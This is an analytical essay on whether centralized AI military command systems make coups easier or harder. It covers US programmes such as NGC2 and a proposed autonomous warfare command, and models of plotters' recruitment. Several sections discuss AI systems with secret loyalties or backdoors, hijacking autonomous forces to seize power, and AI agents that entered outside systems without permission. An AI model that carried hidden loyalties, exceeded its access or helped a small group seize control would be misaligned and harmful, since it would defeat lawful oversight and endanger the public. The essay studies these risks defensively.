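# Centralized AI Command Systems as Targets for Coups

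## Coups, command nodes and the move of AI into military command

A centralized AI command system would be software that gathers information from across an armed force, works out what its units should do and sends instructions to many of them from one place. Several militaries run parts of such a system, but none has shown that it runs a complete one.

Coup plotters have long targeted headquarters, telephone exchanges and radio stations first. If an army received its orders through a few pieces of software, whoever controlled the software might control much of the army. The same arrangement could also protect rulers, because they would depend on fewer officers who could betray them. Nobody has publicly documented a coup that captured an AI command system, so any analysis has to draw on the history of human armies, what current systems do, and reasoning about systems that do not yet exist.

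There are roughly four views on the subject. Some people think that whoever seizes the command node controls the force, while others think central control makes a coup harder to carry out. A third view is that captured stations help plotters persuade soldiers but give them no real command. A fourth is that people who already have access matter more than outsiders who storm a headquarters. Much of the disagreement is about whether forces obey whoever holds the command channel, and how much of a force can be taken by capturing one node.

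### What a coup is, and how few people start one

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers or officials, to remove those who govern it, so the term excludes invasions and popular uprisings. In a self-coup, a lawful leader illegally seizes powers that belong to other institutions, such as the legislature or the courts. Like other coup plotters, the leader may need armed units to carry out orders that they have good reason to think are unlawful.

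About half of coup attempts from 1950 to 2010 succeeded. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts and classifies 227 as successful, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week.

Plotters rarely have most of the army with them at the start. Recruiting is dangerous because any officer they approach may report them, so they sound out a few commanders whose troops are near the capital and tell no one else. If four battalions in a hypothetical army of a hundred join the plot and twenty others march on the capital that night to stop them, the plotters probably lose. If the other ninety-six stay in barracks, four may be enough to hold the palace, the defence ministry and the airport. The outcome therefore depends on officers the plotters never approached, many of whom would rather end up on the winning side than fight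 for either. Each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Theorists call this a coordination game, and it is a large part of why broadcasting stations matter to plotters.

Plotters who control communications can cut the government off from loyal units, or they can try to give those units orders of their own. Cutting the government off is the less ambitious aim and the easier one, because it doesn't depend on anyone obeying the plotters.

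### Four things that people call a node

A command node is a place, system or office through which orders to many units must pass. It can be an office with legal authority to give orders, the building where its staff work, the channel that carries the messages, or the software that helps write, sort or execute orders. Following a single order through an invented republic shows the differences between these, which ordinary phrases such as "they have taken the high command" obscure.

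The president wants an armoured brigade to move thirty kilometres and guard the parliament. The constitution lets her order this through the defence minister. The minister tells the chief of the general staff, whose officers in an operations centre write an order specifying the unit, route and hour. Planning software proposes the route and checks the fuel. A duty officer approves the text and sends it over a military network with a code that shows where it came from. At the brigade, a signals officer verifies the code to authenticate the order, which means confirming that it comes from someone entitled to give it. The brigade commander reads the order, may phone a friend at division to ask what is happening, and then tells his battalions to start their engines.

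Plotters who control only one part of the command system can't count on moving the brigade. A deputy minister who locks up his superior and claims the office can't reach the brigade if the operations centre stops taking his calls. Soldiers can occupy the operations centre, but if the duty officers have left with the codes, or the general staff has moved to a reserve site, the brigade will receive nothing from the building that it ought to accept. Plotters who control the network can block messages and send their own, but they still need valid codes, and the brigade commander has to believe the president might want what they order. Someone who has tampered with the planning software can send the column down a slow road or show the staff a false map, but he can't make the brigade set out, because one person signs the order and another has to carry it out.

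The method of attack varies with the target. Seizure means taking a node by physical force, which suits buildings and transmitters. Hijacking means using software, stolen authority or inside help to control the orders a node issues. A hijacker can do this without disturbing the building or its staff, so the units receiving the orders may have no reason to suspect anything.

In this story, the separation between the channel, the software, the building and the president's legal office depends mostly on people. If the brigade is replaced with unmanned vehicles that accept any correctly coded message, there is no commander left to phone his friend. If the duty officer is replaced too, the software drafts, approves and sends the order itself. The channel and the software are then hard to tell apart, the building is wherever the servers are, and the president's legal office is just an entry in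 a table of authorized users. How much a plotter gains from one node depends on how far the four have merged.

### Centralized and decentralized command

Command is centralized when a few people or systems decide for many units and those units may not act on their own judgment. A headquarters can plan for an entire army and still leave command fairly decentralized if local commanders may depart from the plan when it stops making sense. NATO armies teach a version of this called mission command, in which the senior officer states the purpose and subordinates choose the means and carry on if they lose contact. Nuclear forces are much more centralized. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and no missile crew may decide on one for itself.

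Decentralized units are harder to paralyse because they can keep operating after losing a headquarters. They are also more used to acting without permission, which may worry a ruler who fears a coup. The same software can support centralized or decentralized command. A shared digital map lets a general direct a platoon from a thousand kilometres away, but it also lets the platoon's lieutenant see enough to act without asking the general. Which happens depends on the permissions that designers and commanders write into the system.

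### The dilemma of the strong army

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also the force most able to overthrow him. Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-Military Problematique*, treated this as the basic puzzle of civil-military relations, and later scholars often call it the guardianship dilemma. A ruler who withholds weapons and talent from his army to prevent a coup may lose to rebels or neighbours.

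Coup-proofing refers to measures a ruler takes to make a coup by his own forces less likely to happen or to succeed. He can promote relatives, rotate commanders before they build a following, post political officers in the units, or forbid brigades to train together. Many of these measures also make the army worse at fighting a foreign enemy, because officers who barely know one another coordinate badly.

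Counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed forces under separate command so that each can resist the others, is the form of coup-proofing most relevant to command nodes. Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's Republican Guard separate from the regular army, and later created a Special Republican Guard to protect the regime in Baghdad. A plotter who captured the regular army's headquarters would still have faced both guard forces. But the guards had their own weapons and commanders, so they could also threaten the regime they protected. The evidence on whether counterbalancing works is mixed.

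The dilemma has always come from a ruler's dependence on other people. If he needs five hundred officers to move his army, any of them could plot against him, and any of them might refuse an illegal order, including one of his own. AI affects coups mainly by changing how many officers are needed.

### What AI does in command by late 2026

Most AI now in command posts processes information, and people still give the orders. The best-known example is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. The system, built by Palantir, puts reports from satellites, drones, radars and other sources on one map, a process called data fusion. It also marks possible targets and lets staff pass a proposed target from analyst to commander to firing unit inside one program. NATO bought a version in 2025.

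Emelia Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about twenty people using the Maven system in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the work of a targeting staff that had numbered some two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. The ratio is imprecise because it compares a peacetime unit with a wartime one. Even a much smaller reduction in staff would leave fewer people between a decision and a strike who might notice that something was wrong.

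Planning is at an earlier stage. Software can draft orders, compare possible courses of action and estimate supplies, and staff officers correct the results. The US Senate Armed Services Committee, in its summary of the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027, called for a department-wide "ecosystem" for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting. It also asked for a strategy to spread common operating pictures, the shared maps described above, across the services, and for authoritative security standards for AI agents. The request for standards suggests that the senators did not consider the security of these agents settled.

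Some weapons already have limited autonomy and can select and strike targets without further instruction once a person activates them. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate bill would make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

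The senators wrote these rules with malfunctions and unlawful strikes in mind, but the rules also matter for coups. Records of who directed a weapon and why it chose its target would make a hijacking harder to hide afterwards. A loyal commander could use the power to halt a weapon to stop a hijacked drone, but a plotter who gained that power could ground drones the government had sent against him.

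Less is reliably known about China and Russia. In 2016 Xi Jinping reorganized the Chinese armed forces into five theatre commands under a joint operations command centre, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the military. State media showed him visiting the centre as its commander-in-chief. Chinese military writers have written extensively about "intelligentized" warfare, including the use of AI to assist or speed up commanders' decisions. It is not publicly known how much of this the Beijing centre uses. Chinese units also have political commissars and party committees who share in major decisions, so controlling a technical command channel would not by itself secure the agreement of everyone a coup would need.

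Russia opened its National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014 to monitor the armed forces and coordinate the defence ministry with other agencies. The ministry has made large claims about the centre's computing power that outsiders cannot check. Both countries therefore have command nodes in the sense of prominent central headquarters, but public evidence does not show that software in either headquarters can move forces without officers.

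### The proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems

A US proposal comes closest to creating a single institution for military robots. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in its defense bill. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported that a four-star general would lead it. Combatant commands are the top-level US headquarters that run operations for a region or a function. This would be the first new one since 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

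Accounts differ on how binding the provision is. The Arms Control Association wrote that the committee wanted to "mandate" the command, but the committee's own summary describes the provision as "permitting" it. The summary is the better guide to what the committee meant, and on that reading the Pentagon could create the command but would not have to.

According to Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said the command would standardize how all the services use unmanned systems in combat. Critics in the same article expected duplication, cost and a steady push for a wider mission. The Air & Space Forces Association, which advocates for the Air Force and Space Force, also objected. In a letter that AFA (2026) made public, its leaders warned that the command would "greatly complicate" how every service develops, buys and uses unmanned systems.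 These objections concern bureaucracy, not the risk of a coup.

On September 30, 2026, without waiting for Congress, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and a temporary team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it. The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over buying equipment that ordinarily belong to the Army, the Navy and the other services. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported that Hegseth argued scaling up quickly requires a centralized structure, and that Congress had not approved the roughly $50 billion he wanted for autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent obtained a memorandum of November 30 for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In it, the project's leaders committed to nominating a commander by January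 7, 2027 and reaching initial capability by October 1, 2027.

At the start of December, Congress had still not passed the statute that a new combatant command needs. The Senate committee reported its bill in June, but a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on July 14, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The House passed its own bill on July 22, and the two bills still differed on the command, among other points. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the committees' leaders were still negotiating as Congress returned from Thanksgiving. If they fail to finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the work begins again under Democratic chairmen. The November memorandum offers a way around delay, saying that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

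The plans so far suggest that the proposed command would be weaker than the single node that the strongest arguments about coups require. The Arms Control Association listed its tasks as generating forces, joint training, interoperability, doctrine and operational employment through other commands, so a drone unit in the Pacific would still fight under the Pacific commander. The Army is setting up its own autonomous systems command, and its acting secretary plans to give drones and ground robots directly to operational units instead of gathering them in special formations, according to Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026).

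Standardization is the more serious concern. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* listed the Autonomous Warfare Command's portfolio as drones, AI, and command and control systems. If one office chose the control software for every service, separate chains of command could end up with a shared vulnerability, a single flaw that anyone able to exploit in one system could exploit in all of them. This danger would differ from that of a general who gives orders to all the robots, and an organization chart would not reveal it. No published design yet shows how much software the services would share.

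### The distance from present systems to an automated force

The most worrying arguments about AI and coups depend on three assumptions: the force consists mainly of machines, it takes its orders from a few AI systems, and nobody in between could refuse. Some also depend on the systems having a singular or secret loyalty. A system with a singular loyalty would be openly designed to obey one person or small group above the law and institutions. A system with a secret loyalty would have a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve.

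No military is known to have a force of this kind. The Senate bill that would permit a robot command would also authorize about 1.34 million active-duty troops, some 40,000 more than the year before. Hegseth has spoken of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later, so machines may outnumber soldiers fairly soon. Their number is a poor measure of control, because a one-way attack drone can destroy a building but cannot arrest a cabinet, guard a parliament for a month or run a checkpoint, and people still decide where most such drones go.

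The long human chain also provides an unplanned check, because a minister, a duty officer, a signals officer and a brigade commander can each stall, question or refuse an order that passes through them. A planner who automates the chain to save time removes this check unless he builds in a replacement. One possible replacement is split authorization, a rule that an order takes effect only when a set number of separate people or bodies approve it. Nuclear forces have long used such rules for certain steps. The Senate bill's demands for supervision and manual control would keep a person able to intervene near each weapon, but this is a weaker safeguard than requiring several people to approve an order before it takes effect.

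## The view that whoever takes the node takes the force

Several writers on AI and coups worry that an armed force would be brittle if machines replaced most of the people who can now stall or refuse an order. They mean that the force could work well until one part failed, and then change hands all at once.

The brittleness argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Orders to most units pass through a few systems.
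- The machines at the other end carry out any order that passes authentication.
- The rest of the force cannot act effectively without those systems.
- Whoever controls the systems therefore controls the force.

If orders pass through only a few systems, a small group can hope to reach all of them. The group doesn't have to persuade anyone if the machines obey any order with a valid code, and it won't meet resistance if everyone else is helpless without the system.

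This view depends largely on the limits of authentication. A valid code shows only that an order came through an account or device with the right to send it. The code is the same whether the minister who owns the account is at her desk or in a cell. A brigade commander might notice that something was wrong, but a vehicle that checks only the code could not detect it.

The argument is stronger for centralized AI systems than for ordinary headquarters because the software would do the staff's work. A captured human headquarters is of little use without its staff, who know where the units are and how to write an order that a battalion can follow. A plotter who gained control of a running AI system could in principle give it one general instruction, such as to hold the capital, and leave it to work out the routes, timings and fuel.

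### How far the premises hold today

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) shows how far one large army has gone towards sending everything through one system. The U.S. Army's public statement *Army leaders* (2026) says NGC2 replaces separate older systems for functions such as artillery, logistics and airspace management with unified data for every level from the soldier to the corps. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counted more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors behind a single interface, built around software from the defence company Anduril. The Army describes a shared data layer as the core of the system, and can vary the applications, servers and communications links between formations.

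NGC2 is still some way short of a single node that controls the whole force. Two divisions tested the prototype, and I Corps headquarters was due to receive it next. The other services have their own command systems. NGC2 also centralizes information more than authority, since commanders use it to see and coordinate but still make the decisions. But it is moving toward the premise, because an intruder who once had to break into separate systems for guns, trucks and aircraft might one day reach all three through one system.

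The premise about obedient machines is already largely true, but it has limited consequences so far. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that today's military AI systems only follow instructions and that human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. Most of the force still consists of people, and a tank crew can refuse an order. Davidson and his colleagues would like future autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists that they are legal, but they expect commanders to be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment. If designers built in such refusals and they worked, a valid code would no longer be enough to control the force.

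In today's armies, the rest of the force can still act without the system. In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a simulated battle across a thousand square miles at Fort Irwin, California. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of it because of poor connections, Axios reported, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup for their new tablets. A tank crew that loses its tablet still has a tank and a radio. But the soldiers kept the whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. A unit that has relied on tablets for ten years may have no whiteboards and nobody who remembers how to run a battle with them.

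Unmanned vehicles depend much more on the command node. Designers decide in advance what a drone does when it loses its link, and the usual choices are to land, circle, fly home or finish its current task. None of these lets it join a loyal general who has set up a new headquarters in another city, unless somebody has prepared it to recognize his orders.

So the three premises hold together only for a largely automated force.

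### Four ways an automated force could change hands

Most published work on this possibility concerns future forces. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a long paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, argued that automated and AI-controlled militaries could make coups more likely. They listed four ways in which someone could take over the controlling systems:

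- political subversion, in which people with legitimate power bend the system to their own use
- backdoors, which are hidden means of access built into a system
- instructions that insiders insert
- cyberattack.

The danger, in their account, could come from a country's enemies, from people at the companies that build the military's systems, or from those already in political power. Only some of these takeovers would be coups. A foreign government that took over another country's drones would be waging war, while a president who did the same to his own army would be attempting a self-coup. Company employees are hard to classify, since they may have deep access to the state's weapons without being part of the state.

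In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that cyberattack, unlike most other ways of fighting, can give the attacker control of a country's military power as well as disabling it. Bombing an airfield only deprives the enemy of it, but hijacking a drone squadron also adds the drones to the attacker's forces. If two sides have a hundred drones each and one disables twenty of the other's, it has a hundred against eighty. If it hijacks the twenty instead, it has a hundred and twenty against eighty.

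MacAskill and Moorhouse made this point with foreign enemies in mind, but it applies at least as well to a domestic plotter, who usually begins with very little force of his own and wants to take over the army intact. Their treatment is short, and they did not try to show that any of the four methods would work against a defended military network.

### The hacking path

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar went further and described a sequence of events in which a military first deploys fully autonomous systems widely, so that machines can do what soldiers do now. A small group then gains access to AI that is much better at cyberattacks than anything available to others, including the defenders. The group uses it to find flaws in many different systems and exploit them simultaneously. It disables some of the machines and takes control of enough others to seize power.

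They illustrated this with a hypothetical president whose government has centralized AI development for national security reasons. He and a few senior officials keep exclusive access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, while the military replaces more and more soldiers with AI-controlled robots. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks a wide range of military systems at once. He disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

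The attackers do not need the whole army. Forethought observed that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a tenth of a country's military AI systems would be enough if they were loyal to a plotter and the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. He was talking about systems with a built-in loyalty, but the same reasoning applies to hacked systems.

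A simple calculation shows how much of a force a plotter must disable to win. Suppose he commands a share *c* of the force, measured by fighting strength, and disables a further share *d*. The rest, 1 − *c* − *d*, resists him. If equal strengths fight evenly, he needs *c* to exceed 1 − *c* − *d*, so *d* must exceed 1 − 2*c*. If he commands a tenth of the force, he must disable more than eight tenths of it, and if he commands a third, he must disable more than another third.

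Human units complicate this calculation because they cannot be hacked. Let *a* be the automated share of the force. The plotter's hijacked and disabled units together cannot exceed *a*, so if every human unit resists, he must command more than 1 − *a*. If the force is 80 percent automated, he must command more than a fifth of its total strength and disable all the remaining machines. If it is half automated, he must command more than half of its total strength, which is more than all the machines combined. On these assumptions, hijacked machines can defeat united human resistance only if machines make up most of the force.

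The assumptions are crude. Plotters need to win only in the capital, and surprise is a large advantage in the first hours. Most importantly, human units may not resist. If most of them stay in barracks to see who wins, a much smaller hijacked force could be enough. But the plotter would then depend on what soldiers expect of one another, and the brittleness argument was supposed to show that those expectations no longer matter.

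The attacker's lead in cyber capability is the most doubtful part of the hacking path. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plot. A defender can usually find and repair the flaws that an attacker's AI can find, if the defender has comparable AI and uses it first. Forethought accordingly recommended that governments use AI to secure their military systems. The path works only if the attacker has a large advantage and acts before the defenders catch up. Davidson and his colleagues think such an advantage could arise if AI began to automate AI research, so that the leading project pulled far ahead, and if a few people in that project or in government kept the best systems to themselves. This is a forecast about how AI will develop, and the hacking path is much less likely to work if several projects stay close together.

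Their second reason why many systems might fall at once was shared vulnerability. If one AI project designed most of a military's autonomous systems in a hurry, it might reuse the same software throughout. The US Navy's Columbia and Virginia submarine classes already have so many systems in common that the Navy tests their cyber security under a single plan, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons under realistic conditions.

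Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that militaries are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that current systems are neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

### What official tests show about military cyber security

The claim that militaries are vulnerable has good support. DOT&E judges whether a system is survivable, which roughly means that it can continue its mission under physical or electronic attack. Of the twelve systems it judged in fiscal year 2025, six were survivable, two were partly survivable and four were not. Weakness to cyberattack was the main reason for the poor results. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) were judged survivable. Twelve systems are too few to show that survivability is improving.

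Some gaps in the evidence are also informative. DOT&E said the year's tests were limited partly because some networks and subsystems were off limits to cyber testers. The Cooperative Engagement Capability, one of the closest things the US Navy has to a shared command network for air defence, merges radar data from several ships and aircraft into one picture that crews can use to direct weapons. The Navy had intended to finish cyber testing the system aboard the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* that year, but unplanned maintenance prevented it, and DOT&E still lacked the data to judge the carrier's version. DOT&E also reported having too little data to say how well the architecture that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand a cyberattack.

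A system can fail such a test because testers could blind it, slow it down or read its messages, and DOT&E's public summary does not separate these cases from those in which testers could give it orders. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, did record cases of control in an older report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the major weapons they examined between 2012 and 2017, and in one case a team of two gained full control of a system within a day. Some programme officials dismissed such results as unrealistic, and the systems belonged to an earlier generation, but the audit still shows that taking command of a weapon, rather than just breaking it, is possible in practice.

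NGC2 is the most relevant case because it is new, combines many functions and is meant for the whole Army. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo on its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carried Reuters' account of the memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify the software itself. Any authorized user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what users did there. Outside companies had supplied applications that the Army had not assessed, one of which contained 25 serious flaws. Chiulli concluded that the likelihood of an adversary gaining lasting, undetectable access required the Army to treat the system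 as "very high risk".

The memo was mainly about who could see information rather than who could order fire missions, but the two were more closely connected than they might appear. That same month, Anduril publicized an exercise in which soldiers using the system had fired 26 live howitzer missions. The missing logs would also matter in a coup. If nobody can establish which user did what, loyal officers will struggle to show that an order was false, and a plotter can easily claim that a genuine countermanding order is false.

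The companies and the Army questioned how much the findings still mattered by the time they became public. Anduril told Reuters that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of Anduril's partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the Army's process for ranking and mitigating weaknesses. Collins (2025) wrote in the trade press that the Army had resolved those weaknesses. No one in these accounts denied that the memo was genuine or that the early prototype had the flaws.

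The following summer, Army officials told Axios that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, with further scans while it ran, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed the platform's defences over the previous year. In a recent test, monitoring tools had detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is roughly the monitoring ability that Chiulli had found missing. The fixes are probably real, but the evidence comes from the Army and its contractors. It would be more convincing if an outside team had tried to break in again and published the result.

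The same reporting gives a small example of security giving way to ease of use. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with other checks running in the background. The commanders were surely right, since soldiers will work around a system they cannot use in battle. An army at war will make many such choices in favour of speed, and each one makes security depend more on the checks that remain.

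### What AI adds to the attacker's side

AI matters to the hacking path mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. To break into dozens of different military systems in one night, a plotter today would need a large team of experts and would have to trust all of them to keep the secret. An AI system that could do the work would replace most of that team.

Tests suggest that such systems are getting closer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them carry out simulated attacks on computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A military network attacked during a coup would have people watching it, and they would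 have a strong reason to shut systems down. The result is good evidence that a model can carry out a long series of steps without help, but it is weak evidence of how a model would perform against active defenders.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered the systems of outside organizations without permission. These incidents and the simulations make AI-run intrusion hard to dismiss as science fiction. They do not show that anyone has the overwhelming lead over defenders that Davidson and his colleagues describe, and breaking into one network is weak evidence that an attacker could control hundreds of different machines at once.

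### Disabling a force and commanding it

Breaking a machine is easier than using it. An attacker can stop a vehicle by making one essential thing fail, such as its link, navigation or power, but to drive it he needs all of them to keep working and must understand them well enough to produce the movement he wants. The war in Ukraine roughly illustrates the difference. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukrainian forces were losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely to Russian electronic warfare. Reports of one side capturing the other's drones in flight and turning them on their owner are far rarer.

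This objection seriously weakens the claim that whoever takes the node takes the force. It weakens the wider fear of a coup less, because some plotters may only need to disable the forces that would oppose them. If a few human battalions are already in the plot, software that immobilizes everyone else's vehicles and cuts their communications could do what plotters once did by occupying the telephone exchange. Defensive tools could also be used this way, since whoever can quarantine suspicious applications can also quarantine healthy ones. Such a mixed coup requires much less automation than one carried out entirely by hijacked machines, and on present trends it is the closest to becoming feasible. But the plotters would need willing soldiers, as in earlier coups, and soldiers on the other side could still reach the palace on foot with rifles.

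Advanced AI could make it easier for a plotter who can disable a force to command it as well. Using a captured force is difficult mostly because it takes knowledge and staff work, which a sufficiently capable AI system could supply. A central command system might supply both by itself if the plotter captured it intact. The objection, though strong against an attack on thousands of separate weapons, is therefore weaker against the capture of one system that already directs them all.

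### Separate networks

Militaries run on many networks. The United States keeps its unclassified, secret and top secret networks apart, and handles nuclear command separately. Different services buy different equipment. DOT&E had 173 systems on its oversight list in September 2025, from submarines to the Army's payroll software, and breaking into one would not by itself give an intruder access to another.

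Separating military networks does not fully protect them. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that malicious software had spread through both unclassified and classified military networks in 2008. Separate networks may also share a vulnerability if they use the same supplier. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, seems aware of this risk, since its reports recommend cyber assessments of the military's software factories and supply chains.

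Commanders also have reasons to remove the separation between systems. NGC2 is meant to join data that used to sit in separate systems, because a unit that can see everything in one place can act faster. According to Chiulli, the early prototype had very little to keep one user or application away from another's data. Better access controls can restore some separation, but they are software too and may have flaws. Separation is a good reason to doubt that anyone could hijack a whole military today, but whether it remains one depends on choices armies are making now, mostly for reasons unrelated to coups.

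### Holding control for days

A coup takes longer than a hack, and a hijacker might have to keep control of the machines for days to meet Powell and Thyne's one-week test of success. The victims would try to get them back, and could change the codes, restore clean copies of the software, switch off transmitters or send engineers to physically disconnect the servers. The machines would also need charging, fuel and ammunition, and people still do most of this work. Without its mechanics, a hijacked armoured column would be useful for perhaps a day or two.

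However, a plotter may not need the hijacked machines for long. If he can hold the capital for a few hours and make the coup look settled, officials and officers may start to obey him for ordinary human reasons, and he can then do without the machines. The machines would also keep running longer in a force that had automated its depots and repair shops as well as its weapons.

Recovery also depends on who is attacking, because someone must have the authority to revoke the codes and order the engineers in. Against a foreign hacker or a rebellious colonel, the government has that authority and strong reasons to use it. In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, the hijacker is the president, and the officials who would normally restore the system work for him. A general who cut off the command network to stop him would be disobeying his lawful superior, and might not yet be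 able to prove that the president had done anything wrong.

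## The view that central control makes a coup harder

A ruler who fears a coup already depends on hundreds of officers who can each put armed men on the street. He may decide that the risk of someone capturing the command system is much smaller than the risk from those officers.

### What a ruler gains

Coups usually start with officers who can order troops out of barracks without asking anyone. In September 1954 General Nguyen Van Hinh, chief of staff of the Vietnamese National Army, boasted that he could start a coup against Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's new leader, with one telephone call. Talmadge (2016) recounted this in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, a comparison of the North and South Vietnamese armies. She explained that field commanders with their own authority can turn their units on the government before its leaders know. If every troop movement needs approval from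 the top, leaders can treat any unapproved movement as a warning.

Central control also leaves fewer people to watch. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a study of how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves, reports that Saddam Hussein's Military Security Service had about 5,000 members, enough to place agents in every Iraqi formation at every level. If only a few dozen people could send orders to the army, a ruler could investigate each of them far more thoroughly with a much smaller service.

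A ruler could also isolate a unit he suspected. The Saudi air force commonly limited the fuel for training flights, which kept a rebellious pilot from flying far. Command software could in principle isolate a whole brigade within minutes by rejecting its codes or its requests for fuel and ammunition.

Perhaps the most valuable benefit to a ruler who fears a coup is that his orders would no longer depend on each commander's consent. Jack Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, pointed out that an army can betray a dictator by overthrowing him or by declining to defend him against somebody else. Surveillance helps little against the second kind of betrayal, because an officer who stays in barracks has done nothing that looks like a plot. Machines that obey any authenticated order would defend the ruler when he told them to. Forethought noted that even dictators rely on other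 people to stay in power, and that leaders might replace employees with AI systems because the systems were more loyal. A leader could want this for everyday reasons, without planning to seize more power.

The part of this argument about AI is a prediction. The armies now buying command software say they want speed, and nobody has shown that a government bought such a system because it feared its own officers.

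### A model of recruitment

Central control reduces the number of people who could start a coup, but it also reduces the number a plotter has to recruit. The number of recruits matters because, as Quinlivan explained, the more units a plot needs, the more messages the plotters must exchange, and the more likely someone is to discover the plot.

Suppose a plot under dispersed command needs ten commanders. Each commander the plotters approach either joins the plot, with probability 0.9, or reports it, with probability 0.1. The commanders decide independently, and a single report ends the plot. The probability that the plot survives recruitment is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

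Suppose instead that under central command the plotters need two insiders at the node and can recruit each one undetected with probability *q*. They recruit both undetected with probability *q*². Centralization makes the ruler safer only if *q*² is below 0.35, which means *q* is below about 0.59.

So the insiders have to be much more loyal than ordinary officers. An approach to a commander ends in betrayal one time in ten, but an approach to an insider would have to end in betrayal about four times in ten for the ruler to be no worse off. If the insiders were no more loyal than his commanders, the plot would survive 81 percent of the time, more than twice as often as before. If he could get *q* down to 0.4, it would survive only 16 percent of the time.

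More generally, suppose a plot needs *n* commanders without centralization, or *m* insiders with it. If each commander would join with probability *p* and each insider with probability *q*, centralization is safer when *q* is less than *p* raised to the power *n*/*m*. The table gives this threshold when *n* is 10.

| Insiders the plot needs | Commanders recruitable at 0.80 | At 0.90 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
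| 1 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Centralizing command is a bad choice for almost any ruler if one person can turn the node over to a plotter. It is much easier to justify if that takes three insiders, which is the basic reason for split authorization. The benefit also depends on the officers' loyalty. A ruler gains a great deal from centralizing if nearly all the officers would join a plot, but little if they are fairly loyal, because a plot among ten of them would probably fail anyway. The rulers who trust their armies least therefore have the best reason to centralize.

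The answer also depends on the assumption that a coup needs ten commanders. If most of an army will wait in barracks to see who wins, four may be enough, and a plot among four survives recruitment about 66 percent of the time. The break-even value for two insiders then rises to 0.81. When most officers are bystanders, dispersed command protects a ruler less than it seems to.

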